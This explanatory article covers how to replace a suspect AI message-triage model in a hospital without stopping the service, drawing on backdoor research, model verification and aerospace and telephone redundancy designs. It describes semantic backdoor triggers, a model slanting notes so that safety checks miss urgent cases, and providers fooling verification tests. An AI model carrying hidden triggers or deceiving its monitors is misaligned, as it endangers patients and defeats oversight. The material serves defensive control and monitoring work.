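# Replacing a suspect AI model in a critical service without interrupting the service

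## Replacing a suspected model that is still in use

Replacing a suspect AI model means substituting another model for one its operator no longer trusts, while the service keeps running. Engineers have swapped parts of running systems for decades, but a suspect model is harder to replace because the operator fears a hidden behaviour, meaning harmful conduct that ordinary use does not reveal. Watching the service will therefore not show whether the old model has the fault or whether the new one lacks it.

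Organisations often cannot switch a suspect model off, because they no longer have the staff to do its work. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. Written messages from patients have also grown faster than staff could absorb. American clinics received 0.99 messages per active patient in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, while office visits rose only 17%, according to a study of about 8 billion encounters summarised by the managed-care journal AJMC (2026).

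### A hospital's message sorter

A hypothetical hospital network receives 100,000 patient messages a day. A language model, which we will call S (for "suspect"), assigns each message one of four levels of urgency (emergency, same day, this week, routine) and writes a short note for whoever will answer it. Nurses have begun to suspect that S ranks some urgent messages too low, but they have only a handful of cases and don't know what those cases have in common.

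The invented network is somewhat larger than real ones. Liu, Kaercher and colleagues (2024) reported in *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* that Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California sent 4.7 million messages between April and August 2023, about 31,000 a day. Language software that predates today's large models flagged 7.6% of them as possible emergencies. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), physicians read 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and found a hazard in 8.2%. The invented network can therefore expect roughly 8,000 urgent messages a day.

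### How a language model can hide a fault

A language model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, billions of numbers that are set automatically during training. Engineers cannot yet reliably find a rule such as "rank these patients lower" by inspecting them. The operator steers the model with a prompt, the written instructions that accompany each message. Here the prompt defines the four levels and the form of the note. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats a system's behaviour as a function of its code, data, weights, prompt and computing environment. A fault that seems to come from S might therefore be in the prompt or the surrounding code, and replacing the weights would not fix it.

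The same message can also get different levels on different runs. Models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, and *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) lists other causes, including rounding in the arithmetic and unannounced supplier updates. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used records of 16,107 walk-in visits to a German emergency department and found substantial variability between repeat runs in 23% of cases. So one message that S ranked too low is weak evidence. The nurses would have to run it many times and compare the share of low rankings with the share for similar messages.

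A trigger is the input or condition that sets off a hidden behaviour. Researchers call a planted trigger a backdoor, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) adds to the definition that the model behaves normally on clean inputs. A trigger can be an odd string of characters, or it can depend on what the input means. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted triggers that depend on meaning by training models on examples that paired inputs meeting a condition with the bad response, and near misses with ordinary helpful answers. One condition required both a question about policy and a statement that the user held a federal role. With only one of these, the model answered normally. Nurses who added one suspicious feature at a time to an ordinary message would therefore never set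 off such a trigger.

There may be no saboteur. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study with findings close to what the nurses suspect. Researchers paired emergency patients who looked equally ill on arrival and asked three open-source models which of the two to put first. All three did well above chance at first. When the researchers added details such as frequent emergency visits or past psychiatric emergencies, the models became more likely to pass over the patient who later deteriorated. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that either detail flipped the choice in up to about 9.5% of comparisons.

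The evidence available to the operator depends on how the suspicion arose. If a patient whose message S marked routine then arrives by ambulance, the operator has one input that may contain the trigger. If the supplier warns that someone tampered with its training data, the operator learns something about the model's origins but perhaps nothing about the trigger. An audit that compares a year of rankings with what later happened to the patients can yield an error rate, and may also identify a group of patients who fare worse. The fault may also have entered after the supplier finished its work. In a practitioner's account published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, someone pasted a model file into a company's systems without checks, and two weeks later a customer-support assistant was leaking account details to anyone who sounded convincing.

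### The two requirements

Let D be the legitimate workload, meaning the messages patients send, in the proportions in which they arrive. Let T be the trigger set, meaning every input on which S shows the hidden behaviour. Let R be the replacement model. Let q(M, x) be the quality of model M's answer to message x, as independent judges would score it from 0 to 1 over repeated runs.

The workload requirement is that R does the ordinary job about as well as S:

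average of q(R, x) over D ≥ average of q(S, x) over D − δ

Here δ is the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of quality the operator will accept. If S scores 0.90 and the network sets δ at 0.01, R must score at least 0.89. The network has to set δ before it sees R's results, because otherwise it could always choose a margin large enough for R to pass. The scoring should also penalize ranking a message too low more heavily than ranking it too high, since an urgent message in the routine pile does far more harm than a routine message in the urgent pile.

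The trigger requirement concerns the inputs that started the trouble:

for every x in T, the chance that R answers x acceptably ≥ 1 − η

The small number η allows for random variation. In the hospital, an acceptable answer never puts an urgent message at a lower level than a doctor would.

Ordinary acceptance testing works well for the workload requirement. The network draws a sample of messages, has people score the answers, and accepts R if the scores make a true shortfall larger than δ unlikely. Alenezi calls this kind of gate sound when the chance of passing a system that should fail stays below a stated limit. The trigger requirement cannot be tested this way, because nobody can list the members of T to draw a sample from them. A good average score does not show that R meets the trigger requirement either. If ten messages in 100,000 belong to T, R could fail on all ten and lose at most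 one ten-thousandth of its score.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this situation as a game. An attacker starts with a function f and receives a trigger x\* drawn at random from a distribution D. The attacker then builds a second function f\* that differs from f at x\* but on at most a small share ε of D. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f\* with the trigger, and must tell which without ever having both functions to compare. Similarly, the hospital has S but no copy of the honest sorter that S was supposed to be.

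### When the standard of comparison is also the accused

In an ordinary replacement, the old model fills that gap. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, a customer-service software company, replaced the model behind a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The old model, Claude 3 Haiku, was nearing retirement, and the team treated it as "a benchmark for acceptable quality". They dropped three candidates because they could not confidently show an improvement in correctness over it. This was reasonable because customers had been receiving the old model's answers for a long time and nobody suspected it of anything.

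The same procedure goes wrong in the hospital. A replacement that agreed with S on every message would meet the workload requirement but fail the trigger requirement. R has to differ from S on T, and the network does not know which messages are in T. Suppose R marks a message urgent that S marked routine. Either R has made a mistake or S has shown the hidden behaviour, and the network cannot tell which from the disagreement alone. The archive is little help, because S produced the rankings in it and the nurses who answered those messages had read S's notes first.

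The network needs a standard that is independent of both models. Basu and colleagues built one by having three physicians label each message without seeing any AI prediction or one another's labels, with disagreements settled by majority. The physicians' agreement on what counted as a hazard was good but not perfect (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This method is also slow, since labelling 2,000 messages, a fiftieth of what the invented network receives in a day, takes 6,000 readings. The UT Southwestern researchers instead used what later happened to the patients. Outcomes take less work to collect, but they aren't known until later, and a patient who did well because an alert nurse overruled the model looks like a success for the model.

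### The choices on the first day

All this takes weeks, and messages keep arriving in the meantime. The network can keep using S with limits, withdraw it and sort the messages by hand, roll back to an earlier version, or replace it immediately.

Limits can be tailored to the direction of the suspected fault. If S ranks some messages too low, its "emergency" labels remain usable, but the other 92,000 or so messages need a second check. Keyword rules caught only 6% of the hazards in Basu and colleagues' messages, and three leading models of early 2026 caught between 2% and 32%. Their most sensitive arrangement with human review sent a message to a clinician whenever at least two of thirteen tools flagged it. That caught 94% of hazards but flagged 878 messages in every 1,000. At the invented network's volume, this arrangement would send clinicians 87,800 messages a day and still miss about 500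 urgent ones. Limits strict enough to protect patients therefore eliminate most of the labour saving from S.

Withdrawing S is certain to remove the hidden behaviour, but it harms patients by delaying replies. At one minute per message, staff would need about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts, to read each day's 100,000 messages. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) gives the lack of reading time as the reason for using models to sort messages. A study at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group gives some idea of the delay. Automatic flagging there sped up replies by nearly 17 hours, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*. Without S, all 8,000 urgent patients wait longer, including the great majority whom S had been ranking correctly.

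A rollback takes minutes if the operator has kept the earlier version and practised restoring it, which is why ISACA's post recommends timed rehearsals. Rolling back helps only if the fault was introduced after the restored version. The earlier version may also be unavailable because models are retired. Casey and colleagues have had to migrate off a retiring model roughly every twelve months.

Replacing the model immediately risks errors that nobody has yet looked for. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) reports a small comparison that the researchers made after the fact from existing runs. They compared a model that the hosting company Groq was retiring with the replacement Groq recommended. On 50 cases that each called for approval or refusal, the replacement reversed 19 decisions, and approvals fell from 23 to 6. A shift of that size in the message sorter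 would move thousands of patients between piles overnight.

The choice between keeping S and withdrawing it depends on how many messages fall in T, which the network doesn't know. The past rate is a fair guide to next week if the fault is an accident of training, but not if someone planted a trigger, because anyone who knows the trigger can send it at any time. For the hospital, with a few odd cases and no sign of an attacker, strict limits are the best first step. They take effect within hours and avoid introducing an untested model while the network prepares a replacement. Evidence of deliberate tampering would make withdrawal the better choice, at least for the clinics with the sickest patients.

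### Five kinds of replacement

The candidates differ mainly in how much lineage they share with S, that is, the base weights, training data and teacher models behind it.

| Replacement | What it shares with S | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of S | Most of its lineage | The fault may be older than the version |
| A repaired copy of S | Nearly all its weights | The repair may only make the behaviour harder to set off |
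| A new model trained on S's outputs | S's answers, which serve as its lessons | It may inherit the hidden behaviour with the skill |
| The same supplier's next model | Possibly training data and teacher models | The operator can seldom check what carried over |
| Another supplier's model | Perhaps some public training text | It brings unfamiliar errors and may suit the prompt badly |

The more closely the replacement is based on the suspect model, the more likely it is to do the ordinary work in the way staff expect, but also the more likely it is to have the suspected fault.

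Even the supplier's own next model can do worse on some tasks than the one it replaces. Xu and Wu put 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each, and counted a question as changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three of their benchmarks, but results got reliably worse on between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions in each. With the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points. Nearly all of that loss disappeared when the scoring allowed small departures from the required format, but hospital software that expects one of four exact labels would reject such departures.

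A model from a different supplier is less likely to share the suspect model's lineage. An organisation may have to change supplier anyway if it loses trust in the supplier as a whole, as the Pentagon did when it removed Anthropic's Claude. Switching can be easier than operators fear. Casey and colleagues tried eleven models from five companies. Two could not keep to the required output format, but the prompt written for the old model worked surprisingly well on the other nine. The team moved most of the service to Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

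Models from different suppliers can share a fault. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI the same neurological symptoms and varied only the patient's stated age and gender. Google's model sent young men to the emergency room in 23.3% of runs and young women in none. The rates for young men and young women were 96.7% and 6.7% with Anthropic's model, and 66.7% and 6.7% with OpenAI's. The gap disappeared at age 65 in all three models. Wong attributes it to the models settling on idiopathic intracranial hypertension for young women, which epidemiologists link to women of childbearing age, and then treating the case as less urgent. If the nurses are seeing a fault of this kind, the network could change suppliers twice and still have it.

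## From the 1960s: redundant computers and live replacement

Telephone companies faced a version of the hospital's problem in the 1960s, when they began using computers to connect calls. People telephone at all hours, so engineers had to repair and replace the computers while calls were passing through them. The Bell System, which ran most of the American network, put its No. 1 Electronic Switching System into service in 1965. Such exchanges were designed to be out of service for at most a few minutes per year and to mishandle no more than one call in 10,000 (Toy, 1978, *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*).

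Bell's engineers installed two of every essential unit. One processor ran the exchange, and an identical one stood ready to take over. Engineers use the term "hot standby" for a spare that is already running and up to date. Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s, had a similar pair of computers. According to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, monitoring software could transfer control from the first to the second if the first strayed from preset criteria.

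Toy gives a formula for how long a duplicated system should run before both units are down at once:

mean time to failure = μ / 2λ²

Here λ is the rate at which one unit fails and μ is the rate at which staff can repair it. If a unit fails once in 1,000 hours and a repair takes two hours, λ is 0.001 and μ is 0.5, so the pair should last about 250,000 hours, or 28 years. The formula assumes that the two units fail independently, but an error in the program they share can stop both at once.

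### Lockstep and voting

A standby is useful only if something detects the fault. In the No. 1 exchange, the two processors did the same work at the same time and circuits compared them continuously, an arrangement known as lockstep. It works as follows:

1. Both machines receive identical inputs.
2. They run identical programs in step. In the exchange, a single oscillator drove both clocks.
3. At fixed points, circuits compare the values in the two machines. Each matching circuit in the exchange compared 24 bits in every cycle of 5.5 millionths of a second.
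4. If the values differ, the system either halts normal work to find the fault or takes a vote.

With only two machines there is no majority, so a mismatch shows that one is faulty but not which. In the exchange, a mismatch started a diagnostic program that had to work out which half had failed and take it out of service. If the active processor was too damaged to do this, a timer ran out and special circuits tried one combination of subsystems after another until one passed a test. Toy attributes more processor downtime to failures of detection and recovery (35%) than to the hardware itself (20%), and about 30% to mistakes by staff.

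When one of three computers fails, the two working computers agree and outvote it. The Space Shuttle had four primary computers because NASA wanted it to keep working fully after one failure and return safely after a second. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that a vote takes three computers, so a system that must still be able to vote after losing one has to start with four.

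The four computers ran the same program during critical phases such as launch and re-entry. According to NASA's *Data Processing*, they stayed in step by stopping at marked points in the program, where each computer signalled that it was ready and waited for the same signal from the others. If a computer's signal did not arrive within a time limit, the others went on without it.

Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* describes how the computers checked one another. In each cycle, every computer added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others, which checked it bit by bit against their own. A computer whose total was wrong twice in a row received a failure vote, and two such votes marked it as failed on the crew's panel. The comparison used less than 0.2% of the processors' time. With only two computers left, the comparison could still reveal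 a disagreement, but each computer then had to test itself to find out which was at fault. The self-tests that fitted into the time available in flight covered about 89% of the central processor's critical hardware.

### Why copies of a suspect model agree

Lockstep can detect a computer that has stopped following its program, but not an error in the program itself, because every computer makes that error at the same time. NASA's managers came to fear that one bug could disable four working computers during a launch. In 1976 they decided to load the fifth computer with a backup program, which Rockwell wrote separately from IBM's primary program. Later experiments showed that programmers working separately can still make the same mistakes.

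The same limit applies to a language model. Suppose the hospital runs two copies of S, its suspect message sorter, on two servers. Leaving aside random variation, the copies give the same answer to every message, including those in the trigger set T. If a message in T makes the first copy rank a stroke as routine, the second does too, and comparing their answers reveals nothing wrong. Adding more copies would not help, because they would all give the same wrong answer. Lockstep would reveal a server with failing memory or a change made to only one copy, but not a fault that was in the weights before they were copied.

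### Making a language model repeat itself

Lockstep also requires working machines to give identical outputs, which language models normally don't. Even when operators turn off random word choice by setting the model to always pick the most likely word, its output varies. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with random choice turned off. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

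The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add. So the answer to one patient's message can depend on how many other messages arrive at the same time.

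Thinking Machines, an AI company, rewrote the arithmetic routines to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work, announcing a repeatable mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could still cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this might be why operators used the method mainly for debugging and verification. By August 2026, *CoRun* (2026) had shown that the routines need not be identical at every batch size if the server controls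 the shape of the work it gives them. On three large models, its method processed 15% to 324% more work in the same time than the fully batch-independent approach.

The repeatable modes in common use don't yet work for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores from which a model picks its next token, requiring every bit to match. The repeatable mode of vLLM, another common serving program, passed all their tests on one of Meta's Llama models. On Google's Gemma3-4B, it failed all 90 comparisons in which the server split the same prompt into pieces of different sizes. Such mismatches are often too small to change the chosen word, but an operator who relies on exact equality has to test for it on the model and settings in use. Qin and colleagues' system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved by computer, under stated assumptions,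 that its scheduling and reuse of memory cannot affect a request's scores. It ran faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than the ordinary modes of either program.

The hospital could probably accept the loss of speed, since 100,000 messages a day is little more than one per second. In return, the nurses could investigate more easily, because S would always give the same answer to the same message. They could change one phrase and know that any new ranking came from that change. Harmless rewording can still change the ranking of a borderline case, so they would need to try several versions.

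### Proving which model is running

If outputs are repeatable, anyone who holds the approved weights can rerun a request and check that the service returned what those weights produce. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note that this is a simple test of equality when the hardware and software are fixed. They devised a statistical test for providers whose equipment differs from the checker's. The provider and the checker use the same random seed, the number that determines the "random" choices, so more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Where a token differs, the checker measures how much higher its own copy of the model scored another token, and averages these gaps over many tokens. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had compressed the weights to four bits each to save memory. Checking a finished text is often three to five times as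 fast as generating it, because the checker can process the whole text at once.

The hospital could use such a test before it replaces anything. The trouble may come from how the supplier runs S rather than from the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues recall a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some English prompts got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in them. Someone may also have swapped the model file, as in the incident that ISACA published. Later, the same test can confirm that the model now sorting messages is the same replacement, R, that passed the hospital's examinations.

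The checker needs the weights, however, and suppliers of closed models do not share them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gets round this by having the provider record intermediate results of each calculation, sealed with cryptographic fingerprints, and letting the client recompute selected parts inside protected hardware. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) needs no access to the provider's machines. The client sends short questions to the service and to a copy of the model it trusts, such as the developer's own, and compares how often each answer comes back. A dishonest provider could learn to recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Where the hospital can rerun requests itself, it should therefore check real patient messages, picked at random after the answers have arrived.

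A perfect match proves only that the approved weights are in use. Qin and colleagues note that a system can satisfy their definition of determinism and still produce wrong outputs. S will pass all these tests if its fault entered during training.

### The upgrade paradox

Repeatability does not solve the problem of changing the program. Bell's usual method was to load the new program into the standby controller, swap the two controllers' roles, and then update the other one. Anderson, Inberg and colleagues (1988) admit in *Program update in duplicated switching systems*, a patent filed in 1985, that engineers had no effective way to find faults in a new program under field conditions before the swap. In their design, the controller still running the old program starts a timed test on the standby and compares the results with a prepared list of correct ones. This method transfers well to the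 hospital as long as the list comes from doctors and not from S's past answers.

A system that votes has a further difficulty, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes them and nothing changes, however good the upgrade. If they upgrade a majority and the new program has a bug, the system fails. For the hospital, a panel of three models would behave like this, assuming that S is right about the ordinary message in the last column:

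| Panel | Result on a message in T | Result on an ordinary message that R gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| S, S, S | Wrong | Right |
| S, S, R | Wrong, because two copies of S outvote R | Right |
| S, R, R | Right | Wrong, because two copies of R outvote S |
| R, R, R | Right | Wrong |

Changing one model at a time looks gradual, but the whole change in behaviour comes with the second substitution.

Sha and colleagues wrote for factories and weapons systems, where fear of this kind of failure kept outdated software in use. In their example, a plant's research department had found a way to improve yield and quality, but the line manager would not install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to modify them had stopped production.

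### The Simplex architecture

Their answer was to compare results with requirements instead of comparing outputs with each other. They distinguished three kinds of redundancy. Replication uses identical copies. Functional redundancy uses different methods that give the same output, such as two programs that solve the same equations. Analytic redundancy allows the outputs to differ as long as both satisfy the requirements. An oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin are analytically redundant because either keeps a passenger alive.

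This calls for requirements that a computer can check. Sha and colleagues divide the states of a machine into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and the hazardous states between them. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. Safety requirements rule out mishaps. They are separate from performance requirements, such as speed and accuracy, which a system can fail to meet for a while without hurting anyone.

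The design they built on these ideas, the Simplex architecture, has three main parts. The first is a complex controller that performs well, but that nobody can prove is safe. The second is a simple safety controller, which engineers understand and trust even though it performs less well. The third is a decision module, which monitors the state of the machine and switches control to the safety controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that this is easier than checking whether each command is correct, because the decision module only has to predict whether the machine would still be within its limits after the command.

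Sha's simplest example is sorting a list. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify, but a short program can check that its result is in order. Other safeguards stop the fast program from adding, removing or altering items. If the result is out of order or late, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however the fast program works, so a trained neural network can take that program's place.

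Boeing used a related idea in the 777. The 777's normal flight-control software was new and sophisticated, and its secondary controller used control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under Sha's rule, the new software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the old control laws can handle.

Simplex also avoids the upgrade paradox. In the version with three computers, one leads and the other two monitor it. The monitors vote to remove the leader from control only if it breaks the agreed limits, not because its commands differ from their own, so a single upgraded computer can lead and improve the whole system.

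Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced upright that falls unless a controller keeps correcting it. Members of the audience rewrote the control program while it was running and added whatever bugs they liked, but their changes could only improve the balancing, not worsen it. In the three-computer version, one upgraded computer could take over and improve the control, but no error in that computer could degrade the control, even when an attacker had full administrative access to the computer. The report doesn't include the number of trials. The pendulum is also an easy case because sensors can continuously measure how close it is to falling.

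### Simplex against a hidden attacker

In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) applied Simplex to hostile code hidden in the main controller, a danger closer to the hospital's. They had in mind Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial equipment. In one instance it drove a motor at 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, when the normal range was 807 to 1,210. The operators noticed nothing because the worm also altered the readings they saw.

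Mohan and colleagues therefore put the safety controller and the decision module on separate, trusted hardware. This hardware also timed the control program, since they assumed that added code would change its running time. In their pendulum prototype, a difference of 0.6 millionths of a second was enough to reveal an intrusion. Timing would be of little use to the hospital, because a language model does much the same arithmetic for each token whether or not the message contains a trigger.

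The lesson about readings does carry over. If the hospital's safety check reads S's note instead of the patient's message, S controls the information the check receives. A message about sudden weakness in one arm could reach the check as "patient reports fatigue". The check, and any nurse acting as one, must therefore read the patient's own words.

### The four-stage replacement

Simplex replaces a running unit in four stages:

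1. The system creates the new unit alongside the old one.
2. It gives the new unit the live inputs and any state it needs. The new unit starts computing, and the system monitors its output without using it.
3. It waits for the new unit's output to settle.
4. It turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new unit's. It can then delete the old unit.

If several units have to change together, the system waits until all of them have settled and then switches them at once. If any switch fails, it goes back to the old units.

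State is the information about the past that the new unit needs. Without it, a new controller may jolt the machine when it takes over. The message sorter's state includes unanswered messages, the earlier messages in each conversation, and nurses' corrections. A message saying "It's worse today" might be routine or an emergency, depending on what the patient wrote yesterday.

Sha and colleagues allow the new unit to get its state either by copying it from the old unit or by collecting it afresh from the machine's sensors. The second is safer when the old unit is a suspect model. If S's notes make a patient's case sound mild, R may read them and repeat S's low ranking. The hospital should give R the original messages and the medical record, and include earlier rankings only where a nurse has confirmed them from the patient's own words.

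In the second stage, which web companies later developed into shadow deployment, R ranks live messages while staff continue to follow the current rankings. The third stage is harder to transfer. A pendulum controller settles because it tracks one continuous motion, and engineers can see when its commands become steady. Messages arrive separately, so R has nothing to converge on. It shouldn't converge on S, because its rankings must differ from S's on T. The hospital needs a different stopping rule, such as requiring R to rank a sample of preset size with an error rate, as judged by doctors, within the margin.

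The last stage needs two changes. If R fails after the switch, the system should go to the fallback, because going back to the old unit would put S in charge again. The hospital should also keep a copy of S, disconnected from patients, because it may need S to find out what the trigger was.

### Designing the hospital's fallback

The fallback acts as the safety controller, so it has to be simple enough for people to understand completely. Basu and colleagues found that keyword rules, though simple, miss most hazards. The hospital does not have the staff to sort everything by hand.

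A better candidate is for the message page to ask a few yes-or-no questions first when the fallback is on, covering things such as chest pain, trouble breathing, sudden weakness and recent surgery. Answering "yes" to any question, or skipping the questions, would send the message straight to a nurse. The other messages would wait in order of arrival. This gives up S's notes and the finer distinctions between levels to protect the patients in most danger. The hospital would have to measure in advance how often patients with urgent problems answer incorrectly.

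NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* records that managers required the Shuttle's backup program not to make the primary system less reliable and not to add much to the crew's training. While the primary computers flew the vehicle, the backup received the same sensor data. It ignored any data line on which the primary computers behaved unexpectedly, so that their errors could not corrupt it. After the primary system failed, the backup could stay ready for only a short time because it had no fresh data. Astronauts could switch to it by hand but could not switch back.

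The hospital's fallback should therefore keep its own up-to-date list of unanswered messages, taken directly from the patient portal. Staff also need to be able to run the fallback for weeks, because they are trying to avoid going back to S.

A fallback brings faults of its own. About 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first scheduled launch, in April 1981, technicians turned on the backup and could not get it to synchronise with the primary computers. The error was in the primary program, though everyone at first blamed the backup because the primary system had been running perfectly for almost 30 hours. A year earlier, programmers had slightly lengthened a delay in one routine, which created a 1-in-67 chance of a timing error whenever the first computer started up. The error was not dangerous, but it delayed the launch by two days. Garman reports that people on the project still argued about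 whether the backup had made the whole system more reliable or just more complicated. The hospital can reduce this risk by running the fallback on real messages for an hour every month.

### When no safety limit can be checked

The remaining part is the decision module, which has to detect when S or R is about to cause harm. Sha and colleagues assume that the machine's state can be observed. In the hospital, the state that matters is the patient's health, and the network may receive information about it only when an ambulance arrives.

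Some AI services do have limits that a simple program can check. Sha describes an infusion pump that lets patients in pain give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient's judgement, so the system has to be safe whatever the patient does. A maximum dose would also protect patients from an AI model that controlled the pump. Similarly, a limit on the size of a payment would reduce the harm that a model approving refunds could do, although a model with a hidden behaviour could still do harm by keeping payments just below the limit.

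The message sorter has a few limits of this kind. A program can check that every message gets one of the four levels within a minute, or that a patient who had surgery this week is never ranked below "same day". These checks would miss an urgent message that S has marked routine if the sender is outside the listed groups. To catch it, the decision module would have to judge urgency itself, so it would need to be about as capable as the model it supervises. Pooling many weaker tools, as Basu and colleagues did, would leave clinicians reading most of the messages themselves.

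Time is the one margin the hospital can always measure. The hospital could require a person to read every message within a set number of hours, whatever level the model gave it, so that a wrong ranking could delay help by no more than that. A one-day limit would protect someone with a slowly spreading infection but would be far too long for someone having a stroke. A one-hour limit would protect more people, but staff would then read nearly every message almost as soon as it arrived, which is the work the network bought S to avoid.

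## From 1977: independently written programs that fail together

In 1977, a year after NASA decided to give the Shuttle a separately written backup program, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed a general method called N-version programming, in which several programs written independently to one specification vote on the output. It has three steps:

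1. The project writes one specification. It covers what the program must do, the form of its data, the points at which the versions will compare results, and how the comparison works.
2. Two or more teams write programs from the specification without contact with one another, ideally using different algorithms and programming languages.
3. Every program receives every input. A supervising program collects the results and normally uses the one that the majority produced.

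Chen and Avizienis conjectured that teams working separately would seldom make the same mistake. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) described a process meant to make shared mistakes less likely by isolating the teams, controlling how they communicate and requiring their programs to differ.

Voting among three programs can make failure much rarer if the programs fail independently, meaning that one program's failure makes another's no more likely. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) works through a case in which each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, a given pair of programs fails together once in a trillion runs, and a vote of three fails about three times as often. At one run per second, the chance of a failed vote within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without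 independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

Engineers soon put the idea into service. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) described its use in the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their results differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Some engineers also hoped to reduce testing by treating an output as correct whenever two programs agreed. The hospital would rely on the same assumption if it accepted a ranking whenever the replacement R agreed with the suspect model S.

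### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson's experiment tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment had exposed.

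The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the right answers and tested their program until it seemed to work. The program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because using the same test for every program would have filtered out the same faults from all of them.

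They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A single wrong result counted as a failure. If an unusual radar event occurred every ten minutes, a million such events would take about twenty years of use.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, on slightly under 1% of inputs. But the failures clustered on the same inputs. On 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, on 704 of those at least three did, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

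Some coincidences would happen even if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect by taking each program's observed failure rate as its chance of failing on any one input, and then working out:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Multiplying this by a million inputs gives about 127 coincident failures, according to a recalculation in *Reliability via N-version programming*, a 2026 post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. The observed number was ten times as large. Knight and Leveson divided the excess by the standard deviation that chance would produce, about 11, and got 100.51. Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

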